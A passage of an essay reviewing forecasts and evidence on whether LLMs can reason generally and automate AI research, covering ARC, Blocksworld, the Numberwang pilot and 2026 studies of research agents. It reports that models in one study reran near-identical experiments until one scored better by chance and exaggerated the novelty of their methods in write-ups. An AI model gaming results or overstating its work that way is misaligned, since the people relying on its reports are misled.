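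The second forecast is the hardest to judge. In December 2024, a month after eggsyntax had raised the probability to 20%, o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI sampled about a thousand answers per puzzle for that run and had included ARC's public training puzzles in the model's training. Whether the unlikely outcome had happened depends on whether repeated sampling counts as part of using an LLM or as a search wrapped around the model, which would make o3 a hybrid. By March 2026, both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were effectively saturated, and The Decoder credited scaffolding for much of the progress after o3.

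The other two forecasts are hard to judge because of the word "generation". eggsyntax defined it as an increase in computing power like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but companies don't number their models by that measure, and by November eggsyntax was writing about "o2" and "o3" instead. The third forecast also specified Python, a simple loop and at most 10,000 calls per puzzle, but most developers didn't test their systems that way. If generations are counted by product names, the result of the fourth is clear, since GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 both score 98.5%.

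### Whether the models had seen the puzzles before

A commenter on the November update suspected that o1-preview had learned from similar puzzles. Blocksworld and ARC had both been on the internet for years, so newer training data might contain more such puzzles, though the commenter doubted that this explained the whole improvement. eggsyntax replied that Valmeekam and colleagues had anticipated the problem by replacing the odd words with newly generated random strings and rewriting the prompt, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%. ARC had no such check, because nobody had tested o1-preview on the fully private puzzles.

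Replacing a puzzle's terms with random strings doesn't always stop a model from recognising it. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 15 wordings of Blocksworld, one of which consisted of random strings. Given that version, QwQ-32B explicitly recognised Blocksworld, translated the terms back and finished in about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), rather than the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers concluded that some form of the obfuscated test had probably been in its training data. OpenAI kept o1-preview's reasoning hidden, so outsiders could not check whether that model had done the same.

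The researchers saw no sign of recognition with the other 14 wordings, and they found evidence inside the network that the model was working out what the words meant. They tracked the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent each action. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the vectors for words with the same role in different wordings became more alike. When the researchers took vectors from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones, accuracy rose from about a third to as much as 43%.

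Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often identified four of their eight domains from structure alone, for example by inferring that a grid with pushable objects must be the game Sokoban. It never identified the other four. With obfuscation, it solved seven fewer problems in each group. If its success had depended mainly on recognising the domains, its score should have fallen much more in the unrecognised group. Prior exposure probably helped with some of these scores but cannot account for most of them. However, all eight domains came from a 2023 planning competition, so the general type of problem was hardly new.

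Recognition can also be part of thinking. One commenter recalled that the chess champion Viswanathan Anand dismissed perhaps his most creative win by saying the position was the same as in a well-known game from a century earlier, a resemblance only a very strong player could have seen.

### Whether reasoning training was the breakthrough

Valmeekam and colleagues kept their view that ordinary LLMs retrieve rather than reason, and put o1 in a new category, the "large reasoning model". They guessed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach an LLM which chains of thought are useful. In a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), they again described o1 as fundamentally different from its predecessors. eggsyntax thought they were moving the goalposts.

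If they are right, though, LLMs did need a breakthrough, as in the longer-timeline future, but it came sooner than expected in that scenario. OpenAI released it less than three months after eggsyntax's post. Reasoning training fits eggsyntax's broad use of "breakthrough". Astral Codex Ten lists chain of thought and extra computing when the model is used among the landmark discoveries behind modern LLMs, alongside the transformer.

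There are good reasons to call it something less. A commenter on the November update argued that this kind of training leaves a model about as smart as before, but better at turning its intelligence into long, relevant reasoning. Kharlapenko and colleagues found some support for this. When they gave QwQ-32B's written reasoning to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model it was built from, the base model's internal representations adapted in much the same way, only a little more slowly. The base model could already form new meanings, but this ability was of little use when it did not write such reasoning itself, and it solved none of the obfuscated puzzles unaided.

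No one had shown that scaling would fail, either, and reasoning training arrived before anyone had properly tested scaling alone. The same commenter pointed out that until the second half of 2024 no lab had enough computing power to go far beyond GPT-4's scale, so the poor scores of that period came from models of roughly one size.

For timelines, the difficulty of the step matters more than its name. By the end of 2025 nearly every major lab had adopted reasoning training, according to the programmer Simon Willison's annual review, *2025* (2025). Reasoning training took models from solving almost no obfuscated Blocksworld problems to solving about half, and competitors could reproduce the advance within months. The obstacle it overcame is therefore a poor example of the kind that would put AGI far off. This is only one case, and a limit that remains after reasoning training could be much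 harder to remove.

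## Hidden-rule experiments and AI research in practice

A scientist has to decide which examples to look at, whereas a Blocksworld prompt states the rules and the first two versions of ARC supply the examples from which a solver infers a rule. In January 2025, eggsyntax and a collaborator, ncase, published *Numberwang*, a small test of the ability to choose examples. They wanted to know whether LLMs could reason generally, and whether LLMs could do research on their own and so speed up AI development.

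### The Numberwang pilot

They adapted the test from an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, which they misdated to 2019. A hidden rule allows some lists of integers and forbids others. The solver sees three lists that follow the rule, proposes five more, learns which of them follow it, and can repeat this for up to 19 rounds before giving a final answer. eggsyntax and ncase drew up 60 rules, sampled 10 across a range of difficulty, and tried them on 11 LLMs. One prompt began with these lists:

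- 3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18
- 7, 7, 14, 21
- 4, 4, 8

A solver might notice that every number is a multiple of the first one in its list. To check, it might propose (5, 5, 10, 15) and then (2, 2, 4, 6, 10), and get a yes both times. But those lists follow several other rules too, so the solver has learned little. A better test is (5, 5, 15), which fits the guess but gets a no, so the solver has to look for another rule. The actual rule is that each number after the first either repeats the one before it or is the sum of the two before it.

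The prompt told the models to avoid confirmation bias and look for tests that could prove them wrong, but they didn't do this consistently. Apart from basic errors, this was the main reason they failed. Some added special cases to a guess that the evidence contradicted, when they should have dropped it. Success sometimes depended on whether one of a model's first few guesses happened to be close to the truth.

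On average, the models found 11% of the rules. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found four, and o1-preview found three. Of the other nine models, five found one each and four found none. In about a quarter of cases, mostly with smaller models, the output wasn't in the required format. Excluding those cases would raise the success rate only to about 15%.

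Each model attempted each of the ten rules only once, so the difference between four successes and three means very little. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which scored best, also judged every test list and final answer, including its own, and eggsyntax and ncase had encouraged it to be lenient. Some of the rules were probably familiar to the models too. They did better than expected on a variant of the hailstone sequence, a number puzzle that many web pages describe.

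The pilot also lacked a proper human comparison. Only about 20% of Wason's subjects found his rule, that the numbers must increase, but he had deliberately given them a misleading example. eggsyntax and ncase played four informal rounds against each other with different rules and solved them in two to 11 turns. They called the pilot's results ambiguous, with "signs of life" in the best models.

### Toy worlds with invented physics

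The larger experiment was meant to remove the problem of familiarity. A program generates a small world of objects with made-up names, properties and operations, along with hidden laws that connect them. In eggsyntax and ncase's example, the objects are called zorples, each has a numerical "zibblosity", and "splorficating" a zorple might double that number. The model requests experiments, an automated lab assistant reports the results without offering help, and the researchers test whether the model has worked out the laws. They can make the world as complicated as they like.

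eggsyntax and ncase explained in advance what failure would mean. LLMs could still help with research, and one scientist might direct a handful of them and work a few times faster. But nobody could start up a thousand of them, point them at a problem and leave them to it. Success would suggest that autonomous research was fairly near and that scaling would probably be enough, although the toy worlds were almost the simplest version of research and real problems might need several more orders of magnitude.

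*General Reasoning in LLMs* reports that LLMs could do research in these worlds, but not reliably. In April 2025 eggsyntax hoped to share data within about a month. In February 2026 the page still listed the full write-up as "Forthcoming" and gave no scores, so outsiders could not tell how complicated the worlds were or how often the models failed.

eggsyntax did not regard the unreliability as a serious obstacle, because research by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, suggested that reliability improves fairly predictably over time. This is the argument about compounding errors again, and it works only if the failures are occasional slips.

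eggsyntax's estimate of the chance that LLMs would become able to do original AI research had risen from 65% in June 2024 to 80% that November, after o1-preview's results. The sequence page gives an 85% chance that LLMs will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they will reach AGI. Both figures assume that progress continues as expected, without a shortage of data or computing power. The rise from 80% to 85% is hard to interpret, since a meaningful contribution may be easier than original research and the earlier forecasts did not state that condition. None of these forecasts gives a date, either. They express confidence that LLMs can get there, but leave open how long it will take.

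### AI research in 2026

By 2026 researchers could test LLMs on AI research itself. The models did best when somebody else had chosen the problem and results came back quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight new problems, such as choosing data to train a model on. The models only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran every experiment, with up to 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each. A model that needed ten hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20 was counted as twice as efficient.

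The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, had doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration.

To examine originality, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 submissions by whether they tuned a known method, combined known methods, modified one, or contained a component not found in the literature. None of the 540 contained a new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions, 72% of which combined known methods. People could evidently do well on these problems without inventing anything, so the result doesn't show that LLMs are unable to invent.

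The quick feedback matters too. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half. Researchers usually aren't given a scoring method either. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a task with no score to improve. They gave each of two agents the central question of a different unpublished paper. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

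The agents did all the engineering, although nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to fail at it. Their initial hypotheses were also much like those of the human authors. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats to the text. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

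The same failures appeared in both runs, and again when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, so they don't look like occasional slips. That counts against the idea that making each step more reliable would be enough, at least for those models. Still, the study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers scored the papers 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, higher than the overall verdicts would suggest. The agents were weakest at judging whether an idea had been tested fairly and whether the work was good enough.

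The most direct test of invention came from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to devise a new training method as good as a recently published human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing the human method or could use the internet, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

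Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were. Anyone using such agents would have to check all their work, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, fell short of the paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training, so part of the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea.

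Owen and Bye chose a single successful innovation, which set a demanding standard. Many human researchers given the same computing power would also have failed to find something as good. But other studies have also found little invention. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran models including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as autonomous researchers without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

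LLMs also seem weaker at choosing what to study than at designing the study. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short of it on concrete approaches. A truly original proposal would also score badly on this test, because nobody would have published anything like it. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

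These results may date quickly, since most of the agents that failed ran on models that their developers had replaced by the end of the year. In November, the METR post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Mathematics and new concepts

The evidence from mathematics is much more favourable. By autumn 2026 an OpenAI model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Neither problem had an existing solution that a model could have memorised, so these results are very hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs only extend examples they have seen in simple ways.

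They are a particular problem for the predictions Thane Ruthenis made in *A Bear Case* in March 2025. Ruthenis expected that reinforcement learning would not help LLMs much outside domains where answers are easy to check, and that reports of AI innovating on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Ruthenis also doubted that longer reasoning would lead to AI solving mathematics, but added that if it did, the other predictions might fail too. AI has since come much closer to solving mathematics than Ruthenis expected. The prediction about easy checking has held up better, since agents did well in TasteVal, where they could see from a score how they were doing, and badly on open questions.

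Sceptics on LessWrong now argue that LLMs reach their limit when a problem requires new concepts. In their view, the Navier–Stokes result was an extremely laborious construction from known parts, which a specialist could follow without learning a new way of thinking. They say that other mathematicians usually have to spend weeks or months building new concepts before they understand great human mathematics. They also argue that if forming new concepts were just ordinary reasoning on a larger scale, LLMs should have produced some small ones before solving a problem this big. One could apply the same test to the Riemann proof by asking whether specialists needed new concepts to understand it.

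One proponent of the argument admits a weakness in it, that nobody has precisely defined the difference between new and old concepts. It is also unclear how much this difference matters. Critics replied that an AI could do enormous harm with strategies people already know, and that LLMs working with human researchers might find a better design without inventing much themselves. But if LLMs can't supply new concepts, people would still have to, and AI research would speed up less than in the faster of eggsyntax's two futures.

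### Failures outside training

In April 2025 the writer Kaj Sotala argued from LLMs' surprising reasoning failures that AGI still required qualitative breakthroughs. LLMs had trouble with sliding-block puzzles and lost track of what a character in a story was carrying. Sotala accepted that developers could train a model to do any of these things, but argued that LLMs would then show puzzling weaknesses at other important tasks that nobody had trained them on.

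eggsyntax thought this plausible but recommended caution, because so many earlier predictions about what LLMs could not do had failed. Sotala answered that the record could be read the other way. With each new model, people had said that its benchmark scores finally showed real reasoning, and each time the same kinds of failure had turned up somewhere else. eggsyntax called this "very fair". Sotala had no strong theoretical reason to think that scaling had stopped for good, and based that part of the case on how progress looked at the time.

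Sotala's claim is hard to disprove, because people can always find one more strange failure. It matters for timelines only if the failures stay common in work that people need done. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study fit the claim well, because they handled difficult engineering but gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The improvement on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, fits the claim less well.

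### Continual learning

Many sceptics think the missing ability is continual learning. People learn as they work, but an LLM's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The model can use what is in its current context, but it doesn't keep what it has learned for the next job. Patel gives the example of writing an essay with an LLM, whose suggestions become good after he has rewritten several of its paragraphs. When the session ends, the model loses that understanding of his style. A written summary preserves some of it, but he compares this to teaching someone the saxophone from written notes. On this account, LLMs rarely have deep insights because they can't spend months building on small ones.

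Better memory may provide part of this without a new kind of model. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved its reasoning between moves, although a game is much shorter than a research career. Some sceptics doubt that continually updating the model's parameters would be enough either. They argue that a model trained in the usual way would still need far more examples than a person does to learn a concept.

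One commenter proposed testing this by training a large model on data with all general relativity removed, giving it a textbook on the subject, and then assigning it the work of a competent graduate student. The commenter expected the model to manage routine calculations but fail to find the right way to set up a problem. The test would separate learning from recall much more cleanly than disguised puzzles do, but only someone able to train a large model from scratch could run it.

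Some sceptics have changed their minds without waiting for such a test. One LessWrong writer had bet against rapid progress, suspecting that much recent progress was illusory because developers were fitting their models to benchmarks. In late 2025 the writer admitted underestimating reasoning models, but still saw no very convincing original insights from LLMs. In 2026 the writer conceded the bet, surprised by how well Claude Opus 4.6 had scored. The writer now thought very short timelines more likely than not, and planned to move to research that would produce results sooner.
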